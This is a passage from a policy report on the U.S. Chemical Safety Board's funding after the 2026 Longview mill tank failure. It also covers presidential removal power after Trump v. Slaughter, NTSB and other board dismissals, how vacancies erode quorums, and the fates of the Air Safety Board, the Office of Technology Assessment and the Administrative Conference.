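In late August the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) published its first findings on the tank failure. In July 2025, ten months before the failure, a contractor had inspected the outside of the tank and found that large parts of its steel shell were thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor recommended an internal inspection and repairs, and judged the tank "not fit for continued service" without them. Further inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 also found thin steel. The company did not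 repair the tank, take it out of service or reduce the load on it.

On the day of the accident, a fault elsewhere in the mill stopped white liquor from leaving the tank while more kept flowing in. By 6:22 a.m. the tank was about 90 per cent full, and it failed at about 7:09. The board has not yet determined the cause. Its investigators are examining why the tank stayed in use, how the company maintained its other tanks, and whether regulations and industry guidance were adequate.

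The accident changed the House bill within eight days. On June 3 the Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, that added more than $5 million to restore the board's budget to $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). She told Dake that Simpson, whose state also has a timber industry, understood what such accidents do to families.

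The House Appropriations Committee's Republican majority did not list her amendment among those adopted in *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act* (2026). It mentioned only two from Simpson, one of them a package of "technical, bipartisan changes" that may have included the money. Either way, the bill the committee sent to the House contained $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

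The Longview disaster probably explains the House committee's reversal, since the same committee had kept its $8.2 million figure a year earlier. The disaster may have mattered less to the final outcome, because the Senate had brought the figure back up to $14 million in the previous round, when there had been no disaster on that scale in a committee member's district.

The 2027 appropriation is still unsettled, with no reports of a final law by early December. The Senate's work on full-year bills had stalled in July, according to Picon's *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (2026). Congress instead passed a stopgap law that extends 2026 funding levels through December 11, and Trump signed it in early September, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the full-year bill on November 12.

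When Congress cannot agree on a full-year budget but passes a stopgap law, the board generally keeps the previous year's funding, even if the president has requested $0. If Congress cannot agree on a stopgap either, the board loses its funding along with other agencies, as it did in October 2025.

### Who has defended the board

Gluesenkamp Perez had the most direct reason to defend the board, and she kept doing so after the House vote. In July she wrote to the Senate's appropriators asking for strong funding (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board*, 2026). The same conflict between local accidents and national budgets has arisen in West Virginia, where the Weirton Daily Times ran the headline *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

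Professional bodies did much of the lobbying between accidents. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) describes a year of work, including meetings with the board's leaders and advocacy materials for members to use with lawmakers. The society tells its members that the board's recommendations can help them improve their safety programmes. The Institute of Hazardous Materials Management lobbied both chambers, and its *Chemical Safety Board Funding* presents the $14 million as the result of that work with other organisations. It is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made, because lobbying groups have an interest in claiming credit and the Senate committee had backed $14.4 million six months before the final vote.

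The board cannot fine companies, so they have less to fear from it than from a regulator. That may be why they have not pushed hard for its closure, though some have fought its subpoenas in court. The law firm King & Spalding told its clients that the board's slightly smaller 2026 budget was unlikely to affect them much, which is some evidence that industry is indifferent to the board, but not that industry supports it.

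Workers' representatives have found the board's work useful. Estes, an official from a pulp and paper workers' union, said the August update raised "urgent questions" about how the company had handled the warnings, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). Estes also noted that the update did not establish a specific cause.

In a June 2025 video, the board's chair, Steve Owens, said that it "more than pays for itself" by preventing serious accidents, and he pointed to its more than 1,000 safety recommendations since 1998. The claim is difficult to test because nobody can count the accidents it has prevented. The board's $14 million is about 0.03 per cent of the $42.6 billion in its part of the 2026 spending law.

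The board also has admirers abroad. A speaker at a 2022 U.S. Senate hearing quoted Trish Kerin, the Australian director of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' safety centre, as saying the rest of the world was "jealous of the CSB". She valued it because it investigates to understand what happened, not to prosecute.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also had supporters in the Senate, but it lacked a comparable base of support elsewhere. Companies that have been hacked rarely want a public inquiry, and email theft does not leave bereaved families in a particular congressional district.

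### Does it duplicate the EPA and OSHA?

Six days after the Longview accident, the budget office told OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, that the board is "redundant and duplicates authorities properly vested in EPA and OSHA". The office also called the board unconstitutional because the president does not control it.

The board's staff overstated their case when they replied that theirs was the only federal agency that investigates chemical disasters. The EPA and OSHA also investigate accidents, but mainly to find out whether a company broke the rules they enforce, and they can penalise it if it did. The Occupational Safety and Health Act gives OSHA six months from a violation to issue a citation, which favours clear breaches over slow inquiries into design, maintenance and management.

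John Bresland, a former chair of the board, argued in an opinion piece that the board looks for root causes and publishes the lessons for everyone. A company can comply with every rule and still have an accident, and a regulator is badly placed to judge whether its own rules were too weak. The board often addresses its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA themselves.

Longview is a partial test of whether the board duplicates other agencies' work. Washington runs its own workplace safety programme in OSHA's place, and the state's Department of Labor and Industries and its attorney general both opened inquiries. In late August the state's Department of Ecology issued notice of 35 environmental violations. Any of these investigators could presumably have obtained the July 2025 inspection report. They need much of the same evidence as the board, and the mill's managers may well feel the overlap.

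The two bodies overlap less in how they use the facts. The state can penalise Nippon Dynawave and order changes at one mill. The board is also examining whether national regulations and industry guidance allowed a tank in that condition to stay in service, which matters to every other mill with similar tanks.

The board investigated one of the 27 fatal chemical accidents between October 2014 and September 2015, according to the EPA inspector general's findings as summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemicals* (2016). That record makes it hard to argue that the board is essential to the response to every fatal accident, but the board can hardly have duplicated regulators' work on the 26 it did not examine.

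The budget proposal also weakens the case for having the EPA take over the board's work. The request that would have closed the board in 2027 would have cut the EPA's appropriation by 52 per cent, from $8.8 billion to $4.2 billion, so the agency would have had to find investigators for that work from a much smaller budget.

### Empty seats and internal trouble

Internal problems have damaged the board, as have presidents who wanted to close it. The 2016 inspector general's report described a five-year decline, management problems and low morale following Rafael Moure-Eraso's chairmanship from 2010 to 2015, under President Obama.

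Vacancies became acute under Trump. Kristen Kulinowski resigned in 2020, three months before her term ended, and from May 1 the chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only member. She called herself "a quorum of one", according to Safety+Health's *Biden nominates three for Chemical Safety Board*. She served alone for 21 months, until two Biden nominees, Owens and Sylvia Johnson, took their seats in February 2022, according to AIHA's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022).

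The board's troubles continued under the new members. The managing director, a senior adviser and Lemos all announced their resignations in May and June 2022, and the inspector general ordered a special review. The review concluded that leadership problems, thin staffing and unclear rules for investigations had interfered with the board's "ability to accomplish its mission", according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. Lemos left in July. Catherine Sandoval filled a third seat in February 2023 but resigned in July 2025, about halfway through her term.

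Owens and Johnson have been the only members since, and Trump has not filled the three empty seats. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *FY 2026 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* put the board at 40 per cent of capacity and listed the lack of a full board as one of its four main challenges. The Chemical Safety Board had fewer than 50 employees in December 2025.

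The board has kept working even though Safety+Health describes it as lacking a quorum. Its regulations set a quorum of three, or the number of members in office when there are fewer than three. This rule allowed Lemos to act alone, though it cannot help a board with no members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not have this protection.

The board could have no members within three months. Both remaining terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. Unlike the NTSB's statute, the Clean Air Act does not let members stay until their successors arrive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chairperson Steve Owens* gives Owens a five-year term as chair from January 2023, which would run until January 2028, but it is unclear whether he could serve as chair after his term as a member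 ends.

If both board members leave, the staff could keep collecting evidence with whatever money Congress provides, but nobody could approve a report. The president, who failed six times to end the board's funding, could then stop its reports by nominating no one. The board expects to publish its final Longview report in spring 2027, according to Midland's *Paper Clips*, a company news digest.

Gluesenkamp Perez wants the administration to fill the empty seats, preferably with people who have worked in mills and not only studied chemical engineering. Even a willing president would struggle to do so before the Longview report is due. Biden nominated Owens and Johnson in April 2021, and they took office nine months later. At that pace, someone nominated in early December 2026 would take office in September 2027, months after the due date.

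## Can a president dismiss the members of a board that Congress created?

Since the summer of 2026, a president has usually been able to dismiss the members of such a board. The Supreme Court ruled in June that Congress cannot shield the heads of an agency with executive power from dismissal, and in October a federal judge applied that ruling to the NTSB. The Court left room for a narrow exception for bodies with no executive power. A board that only gathers evidence and gives advice might qualify, but no one yet knows how narrow the exception is. Even without dismissing anyone, a president can often get the same result by leaving seats empty.

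### Removal protection before 2026

The Constitution sets out how senior officials take office but, apart from impeachment, has no rule on removing them. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled for the president, holding that because he must see that the laws are carried out, he has to be able to remove the people who carry them out.

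Nine years later, the Supreme Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without citing any of the three causes in the FTC's statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Court unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a court or legislature more than that of a government department, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

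Congress wrote the same three causes for removal (inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office) into many later statutes, including those of the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court protected a member of a war claims commission even though the commission's statute did not mention removal.

Later rulings narrowed the exception. In 2020 and 2021 the Court struck down removal protections for the single directors of two financial regulators, as Ballotpedia recounts, but it did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court recognised only two groups that Congress could protect from dismissal at will: junior officers with limited duties, and members of multi-member expert bodies that did not wield "substantial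 executive power". An incident review board seemed to fit the second group well.

### What the Court held in Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the three causes. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The Supreme Court suspended that order, took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and ruled against her 6–3 on June 29, 2026.

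In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, all of which are uses of executive power. The Constitution gives that power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it for him. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* except one remark, that the at-will removal rule need not apply to a body exercising "no part of the executive power".

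The decision applies directly only to the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks those now stand on "precarious legal footing". The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*, which it decided the same day. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court upheld the protection of the bank's governors because of the bank's distinct history, and found that the administration had not given the governor whom Trump dismissed a chance to argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the majority had not explained why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

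For an incident review board, the most important change after *Slaughter* is that members who contest their dismissal must now argue that they have no executive power, whereas before they could argue that their executive power was not substantial.

The Court declined to define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises it when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Publishing the cause of a crash or recommending a new valve does not obviously do that. The opinion also cites a passage of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to support the point that some offices have no executive power. In that passage, the Court accepted that a commission partly chosen by congressional leaders could investigate and inform, because Congress could give the same work to one of its own committees. Committees issue subpoenas, so even a power to demand documents may not make a body executive.

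That is the best argument for a purely investigative board, but it is untested. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) pointed out that Roberts's examples of offices outside the rule were the courts and the Federal Reserve, not other agencies. The boards that would gain most from the argument also tend to have other duties that weaken it.

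### The NTSB removals

On May 5, 2025, the deputy director of the White House personnel office sent Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chairman, a brief email removing him from the board immediately without giving a reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. His term was due to run until December 31, 2026.

Brown sued a month later. That August, his lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) filed a brief that relied on the exception for expert bodies without substantial executive power. The government replied that the NTSB's removal protection was unconstitutional. In December Brown, who had been the NTSB's only Black member, added a claim of racial discrimination, saying that the administration had been dismissing Black commissioners across the government (Fortune, 2025). The White House maintained that Trump was within his rights.

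Judge Dabney Friedrich paused the main claim until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, then dismissed the whole case on October 31, 2026. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal by the president. She rejected the discrimination claim because Brown's firing was neutral on its face, but he may refile that claim.

This ruling is unsurprising because the NTSB hears appeals from pilots and mariners, which resembles the in-house judging that counted against the FTC, and has a limited power to impose fines. Neither duty is central to finding out why aircraft crash, so it is unclear whether a board without them would have won. The ruling also came from a single trial judge and does not bind other courts.

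Meanwhile, Trump nominated John DeLeeuw, a former airline safety executive, to Brown's seat in January 2026, and DeLeeuw took office on March 16. Brown filed a second suit to oust him, and Friedrich dismissed it the same day as the first, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. By then Brown had two months of his term left, so even if he had won, he could have returned to work for only a few weeks.

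A quicker victory might not have helped. Trump dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025, the same month he dismissed Brown. A judge reinstated them, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect that July. An appeals court upheld the dismissals in September 2026, and the judge closed the case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

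The second NTSB removal is harder to classify. The White House dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican, on March 6, 2026, without explanation, although his term ran to the end of 2027. After he made his dismissal public, the White House alleged that he had drunk on the job and harassed staff (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). Inman denied the allegations and called his removal "a political hit job". The NTSB had more than 1,000 investigations open at the time (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*).

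If the allegations were true, the White House might have been able to remove Inman lawfully under the old rule, since harassing staff could plausibly count as malfeasance. That rule required the government to name a cause, which the member could then dispute before a judge. Since *Slaughter*, the White House no longer has to allege or prove such misconduct.

Aviation experts regarded the two dismissals as an unusual degree of presidential interference in the NTSB, according to Flying's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House*. The White House did not cite any of the board's findings in either case.

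### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

In January 2025, the president dismissed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The board's statute gives members six-year terms but does not limit the reasons for removing them, so the two had to persuade the court that Congress had implied a limit, as the Supreme Court had found for the War Claims Commission in 1958. Judge Reggie Walton agreed with them in May 2025, reasoning that a board created to check the government's counter-terrorism powers could not do that job if the president could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended his order in July.

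The privacy board is almost purely advisory and has little power over private parties. The argument that it exercises no executive power may therefore be stronger than the same argument for the NTSB. But a judge who accepted it would still have to read into the statute a removal protection that Congress did not write, and the present Supreme Court seems unlikely to encourage that.

Litigation could not restore the quorum quickly in any case. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, had the same problem. Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, a week into his term, and the board lost its three-member quorum. A significant backlog had built up by the time an appeals court ruled against her that December, according to the news site NOTUS.

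### Presidential control against independence

The argument for presidential control is that the Constitution puts one person in charge of the executive branch so that voters know whom to blame. James Madison described a chain in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community. An official whom neither voters nor the president can remove breaks that chain. Roberts added that officials free of the president do not become neutral experts, and often just become more obedient to Congress.

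Incident review boards decide which accidents to investigate fully and how to spend public money, and their findings of probable cause can ruin a company's reputation even though they carry no penalty. If the NTSB mishandled a major inquiry, voters would probably blame the president, who before *Slaughter* could not have replaced its members for poor judgment alone.

The case for independence is that investigators often have to criticise the government. The FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the NTSB frequently has to examine the FAA's conduct. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation for this reason. In the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, Congress found that the board would have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was wholly separate from them.

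That finding concerned separation from other agencies, not from the president. A defender of *Slaughter* could say that the NTSB still has that separation, because the transport secretary cannot dismiss anyone there. But the president has much the same reason as the secretary to want a gentle report, because he appoints the secretary and takes the political damage when the FAA fails.

The argument from accountability to voters seems strong for a regulator's rules and weak for findings of fact, such as the cyber board's. But the same members set a board's priorities and make its findings, so a president cannot use dismissals to regain control of the priorities without also gaining influence over the findings.

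### Is the Chemical Safety Board unconstitutional?

The White House budget office made its version of this argument in June 2026, when it called the Chemical Safety Board "an unconstitutional independent agency". Four weeks later the Court decided *Slaughter*, which has made part of the claim much stronger.

The Clean Air Act allows the removal of the Chemical Safety Board's members for the same three causes as the FTC's. The board can subpoena companies, and since 2020 a rule that Congress told it to write has required them to report serious chemical releases within eight hours. The EPA enforces the rule, but writing rules for private companies is one of the powers that Roberts counted as executive. The board does not judge cases or impose fines, so its members have a somewhat better argument than Brown had, but a court that followed Friedrich's reasoning would probably strike down their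 removal protection.

The office's conclusion does not follow, because an invalid removal clause can be ignored without closing the agency. The FTC lost its removal protection in June and kept its powers, staff and money. If the Chemical Safety Board also lost its protection, the president could dismiss its members at any time and the board would stay open.

The complaint that the president does not control the board is also weak in practice. Trump could have filled a majority of its seats with his own nominees at any point since July 2025, and he has not dismissed the two remaining members, whom President Biden chose.

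### How empty seats do the work of dismissals

Dismissing a board member makes news and usually leads to a lawsuit, but declining to nominate anyone to a vacant seat attracts much less attention, and it is hard to see what a court could order a president to do in response. Federal law lets presidents fill many vacant posts with acting officials, but not seats on independent boards of this kind.

A hypothetical board has five seats, five-year terms and a quorum of three, and one term ends every December 31. A new president takes office on January 20 of year 1, when every seat is full, and nominates nobody. How long the board keeps its quorum then depends on whether it has a holdover rule, which lets members stay after their terms end until their successors arrive.

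| Date | Members without a holdover rule | Members with a holdover rule, if nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, year 1 | 5 | 5 |
| January 1, year 2 | 4 | 5 (1 on an expired term) |
| January 1, year 3 | 3 | 5 (2 on expired terms) |
| January 1, year 4 | 2, no quorum | 5 (3 on expired terms) |
| January 1, year 5 | 1, no quorum | 5 (4 on expired terms) |

Without a holdover rule, the board stops functioning just under three years into the president's term, even if nobody resigns. If any of the three members with the longest terms leaves early, the board loses its quorum on January 1 of year 3 instead.

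The damage also outlasts the president who caused it. When the next president takes office in January of year 5, the example board has one member left and needs two more for a quorum. If the new nominees moved at the nine-month pace of President Biden's nominees to the Chemical Safety Board, the board could act again in October of year 5, after more than 21 months without a quorum. The last of the original terms would end on December 31, leaving the board with two members unless the Senate had confirmed a third nominee.

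With a holdover rule, neglect alone never stops the board. It loses its quorum only when a third member leaves, but members do leave, especially once their fixed terms have ended. The rule also doesn't protect the board from a president who is willing to dismiss members. After *Slaughter*, if the board has any executive power, a president could dismiss three members on the first day and leave it with two, three years sooner than by waiting.

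The quorum rule also matters. Under the Chemical Safety Board's looser rule, the example board could still approve reports with one member in year 5 and would stop only when the last term ended.

The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for Congress to limit presidents after *Slaughter*, and gives the NTSB's as an example. The Senate could refuse to confirm a president's nominees, leaving the agency without the quorum it needs to act. This may work for a regulator that a president wants to use aggressively, but not for an incident review board that he wants to silence, because the lack of a quorum would silence it.

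NTSB vice chairman Michael Graham announced in August 2026 that he would retire on October 2, less than four months after the Senate had confirmed him to a new term. He gave no reason for the timing. According to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, his departure would leave three members, the minimum for a quorum, unless a new one arrived first. At least one of those three is on an expired term, so the quorum would then depend on the NTSB's holdover rule.

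## What happened to bodies that lost their funding or were abolished by reorganisation?

Their work usually continued elsewhere, but only some of the bodies came back, and only after a long gap. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt merged the Air Safety Board into a larger agency, and the United States had no separate accident board for the next 27 years. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment and the Administrative Conference of the United States without repealing their statutes. The conference reopened in 2010, but the office is still closed. Neither investigated accidents, but like an incident review board, both relied on specialists to produce findings that nobody had to act on.

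### The Air Safety Board

Under the U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*, a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority set federal aviation policy, an administrator carried it out, and a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. The board reported its findings to the Authority, which also had to approve the board's rules on reporting accidents, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

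In April 1940, less than two years later, Roosevelt sent Congress a plan to merge the board into the Authority. He used the Reorganization Act of 1939, under which a president's plan took effect unless both houses voted against it. Inaction by Congress, which normally keeps a statutory board in place, would therefore close this one. *Reorganization Plan No. IV* (1940) took effect on June 30. It abolished the offices of the board's three members and gave their duties to the Authority, which it renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board.

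Roosevelt (1940), in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, complained of friction, particularly within the Air Safety Board. He wanted aviation represented in the cabinet and expected to save money by cutting several highly paid posts. His most substantial criticism was that the board was "helpless to take positive steps" to prevent repeat accidents. The body that replaced it could act on its own findings by writing safety rules and suspending certificates. Opponents of the plan had formed what they called a "lobby to save lives", and Roosevelt accused them of defending special interests.

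His criticism applies to every incident review board, including today's NTSB. A merger shortens the path from a finding to a rule, but investigators may then have to blame an accident on a rule their own agency wrote.

Roosevelt also promised that the Civil Aeronautics Board would appoint its own staff and submit its own budget. That is hard to reconcile with the plan, which kept the board's investigations independent of the Secretary of Commerce but put its budgeting and personnel work under his supervision. Friction may not have been Roosevelt's only motive, since he had opposed a separate aviation authority as late as the summer of 1937, according to the encyclopedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*.

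### How accident investigation became independent again

After 1940, air accident investigators worked in the Civil Aeronautics Board's Bureau of Aviation Safety, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The Civil Aeronautics Board also wrote the safety rules until a 1958 law gave that job to a new agency, now the FAA. Congress then created the NTSB as part of the new Department of Transportation, and the NTSB opened in April 1967. The law described it as an independent agency within the department.

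The NTSB was once in the same department as the FAA, which it often investigated, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*. An investigator who blamed the FAA was therefore criticising an agency under the same Secretary. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 ended this arrangement by removing the NTSB from the department completely.

Roosevelt thought investigators would achieve more if they worked close to the people who made the rules, whereas Congress based the 1974 act on the view that they had to be separate to criticise other agencies. The government kept investigating crashes in the meantime, but it had no investigating body that was free of other duties to defend.

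### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its members early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. The office belonged to the legislative branch, so no president could close it. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, set its policies. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers, and its appropriation reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

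Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in January 1995, after their leaders had announced plans to eliminate the office. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, argued that other agencies were doing much the same work, naming the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO). He conceded that the office had "done a good job".

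Some Republicans had a stronger objection, that the office was biased. In the 1980s it had questioned whether President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in 1984 but accused one of its divisions of trying to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a former Democratic congressman, later replied that the office had only reported that the technology would not work as claimed. Packard did not mention bias when he argued for closure. But Frank Lucas, a Republican who was in Congress at the time, said in 2019 that many in his party had thought the office was no longer neutral, according to the Office of Rep. Casten (2019).

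Some members of Congress tried to save the office's work by moving it elsewhere. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, proposed cutting the office's budget by about a third, dropping 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the rest to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would substantially harm the research service because the two worked so differently. The transfer did not go ahead. The office closed in September 1995, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers May Revive Technology Office* (2007), and Congress provided $3.6 million to wind it up.

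The office is dormant rather than abolished because its statute is still in force. Congress could reopen it by funding it and appointing a new oversight board and advisory council. Several members have tried to reopen it. In 2007 the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee and its senior Republican both spoke of reviving the office. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) reported that the appropriations committees instead gave the GAO a much smaller sum that summer to assess technologies.

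The House came closest to restoring the office's funding in 2019, when it voted for $6 million, but the final law included none. That year, Democratic representative Mark Takano and Republican senator Thom Tillis also proposed reopening the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors wanted to "shed the baggage of the past", according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. Their bill's House cosponsors fell from 31 in the Congress that began in 2021 to 11 in the next, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), an advocacy group that reported plans to reintroduce the bill.

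The GAO has taken over part of the work. It started with a pilot study of fingerprint and similar technologies for border control, published in 2002, and had completed 16 technology assessments by 2019. That year it set up a dedicated office with 49 analysts and planned to expand to 140. The older office's 750 publications included background papers and workshop proceedings, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the GAO replaced only some of what Congress lost.

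The replacement also has a weaker legal basis than the old office, which has a statute but no funding. As of 2020, Congress had never given the GAO statutory authority to assess technologies, and relied on instructions in the reports that accompany its spending bills. The GAO's technology office is funded but has no statute of its own. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) proposed writing the office into law.

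### The Administrative Conference of the United States

The Administrative Conference studies how federal agencies write rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress established it by statute in 1964 but gave it no money until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010). The Chemical Safety Board also began without funding in the 1990s. The conference has up to 101 members, including government officials, private lawyers and academics, and only its chair is paid. Between 1968 and 1995 it issued about 200 recommendations, and agencies or Congress carried out more than two-thirds of them at least in part. One recommendation led Congress in 1992 to have the NTSB, not the FAA, judge civil penalty cases against pilots.

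In 1995 the House voted to close the Administrative Conference and the Senate voted to give it $1.8 million. The final bill provided only $600,000, for its "prompt and orderly termination". Jensen (2015), in *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference*, found no definitive reason for the decision. She was a House Judiciary Committee lawyer who later worked on the conference's revival, so she was not neutral. She mentions its obscurity, the Republican drive to shrink the government and anger over a proposal to review the performance of the judges who hear cases inside agencies. Senator Richard Shelby, whose subcommittee was responsible for its budget, had called the conference "basically a waste of money", although he later sponsored the amendment to keep it open.

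Jeffrey Lubbers, the research director, recalled that the conference hurriedly dispersed its archives and dismissed its staff when it closed. Some of its computers went to a new commission on bankruptcy. For more than ten years after the closure, members of Congress kept introducing bills that assigned work to the conference.

The conference's access to agencies was harder to replace than computers. In the mid-2000s the Congressional Research Service commissioned a study of how agencies use panels of scientific advisers. Several agencies were reluctant to take part, even after the leaders of the responsible House subcommittee, one from each party, wrote to ask for their cooperation, and the researchers never finished the study. Jensen argues that the conference would have had more success because many of its members came from those agencies.

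The revival began in 2003, when Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican, became chair of that subcommittee and made the conference a priority. His brother had once been a member. In May 2004 Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, one conservative and one liberal, testified together in its favour. Scalia had chaired the conference in the 1970s, and Breyer had served as the courts' liaison to it. Cannon's bill to renew and update the statute became law that October, about three months after he introduced it, without a recorded vote in either house.

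Congress took nearly five more years to fund the conference. Some members and their staff thought the White House budget office already did the conference's work, so Cannon's aides circulated a memo explaining the difference. Cannon had lost his seat by the time Congress provided $1.5 million in March 2009. The conference could not spend the money without a chair, and President Obama did not nominate one until November. Meanwhile, House appropriators refused to increase its budget for the following year because it had no chair or staff.

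Paul Verkuil took office as chair in April 2010. The next month he told Congress that "restarting an agency is no instant proposition" (Verkuil, 2010, *Statement of Paul R. Verkuil*). He was still hiring and was working from a small space lent by the Federal Trade Commission. He said the surviving statute gave him an excellent foundation, and he relied on advice from former chairs and members. Lubbers, who had moved to a university in the meantime, had helped Cannon's staff throughout. The full conference met in December 2010 and adopted its first recommendation in 15 years.

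The conference has kept its funding since then, although Congress's formal authorisation for its spending expired in 2011. The White House's *Other Independent Agencies* (2026) requested $3.43 million and 14 staff for it for fiscal year 2027. The same budget requested nothing for the Chemical Safety Board.

### Why the conference returned and the office did not

The conference was easier to bring back because its statute had survived, so Cannon could amend an existing law instead of persuading Congress to create an agency. But the office's statute had survived too, so this cannot explain why only the conference returned.

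The best explanation for why the office was not revived is that it had a replacement. When Congress commissioned a study of its need for scientific advice in 2018, the researchers did not evaluate reviving the office, because Congress had been building up the GAO's capacity since 2002. Breyer, by contrast, told Congress that he had found no other institution ready to do what the conference did. The conference's supporters also faced a claim that it duplicated existing work, but the claim rested on a misunderstanding they could correct.

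Cost and reputation probably mattered as well. The conference needed $1.5 million to restart, a quarter of what the House offered the office in 2019. Its dull subject also made it few enemies, whereas the office had taken a position on one of President Reagan's best-known projects. Obscurity left the conference with few defenders in 1995, but it may have helped later because nobody had much reason to oppose the conference's return. Scalia told Congress in 2010 that he was not sure it was "all bad" for such work to go unnoticed.

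It is less clear how much a Republican champion mattered. Cannon belonged to the party that had closed the conference, which must have helped him win over his colleagues. But the office had Republican supporters too, including Tillis, whose party controlled the Senate when the $6 million failed in 2019. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

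If the Chemical Safety Board closed, its position would be more like the office's, because the White House could point to the EPA and OSHA as replacements. The conference could resume studying government procedure after 15 years, but a revived board could not examine accident sites that their owners had cleared and rebuilt years earlier.

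## Does an agency's legal design predict how long it lasts?

An agency's legal design predicts how long it lasts to some extent. In the largest American studies, agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as agencies created by executive action, and the risk rose when the other party took power. But those studies left out purely advisory bodies and counted closures, so they mostly miss boards that still exist in law but have no members. Congress may also write stronger statutes for agencies that would have lasted anyway.

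### How often agencies close

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never died. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) largely confirmed this, finding that about 15 per cent of the federal agencies on his 1923 list had disappeared by 1973. However, his list covered only executive departments and missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

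David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the US government's official directory to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that had since closed. Of the 426 agencies, 251 (59 per cent) had closed by the end of 1997, although the paper gives the share as 62 per cent.

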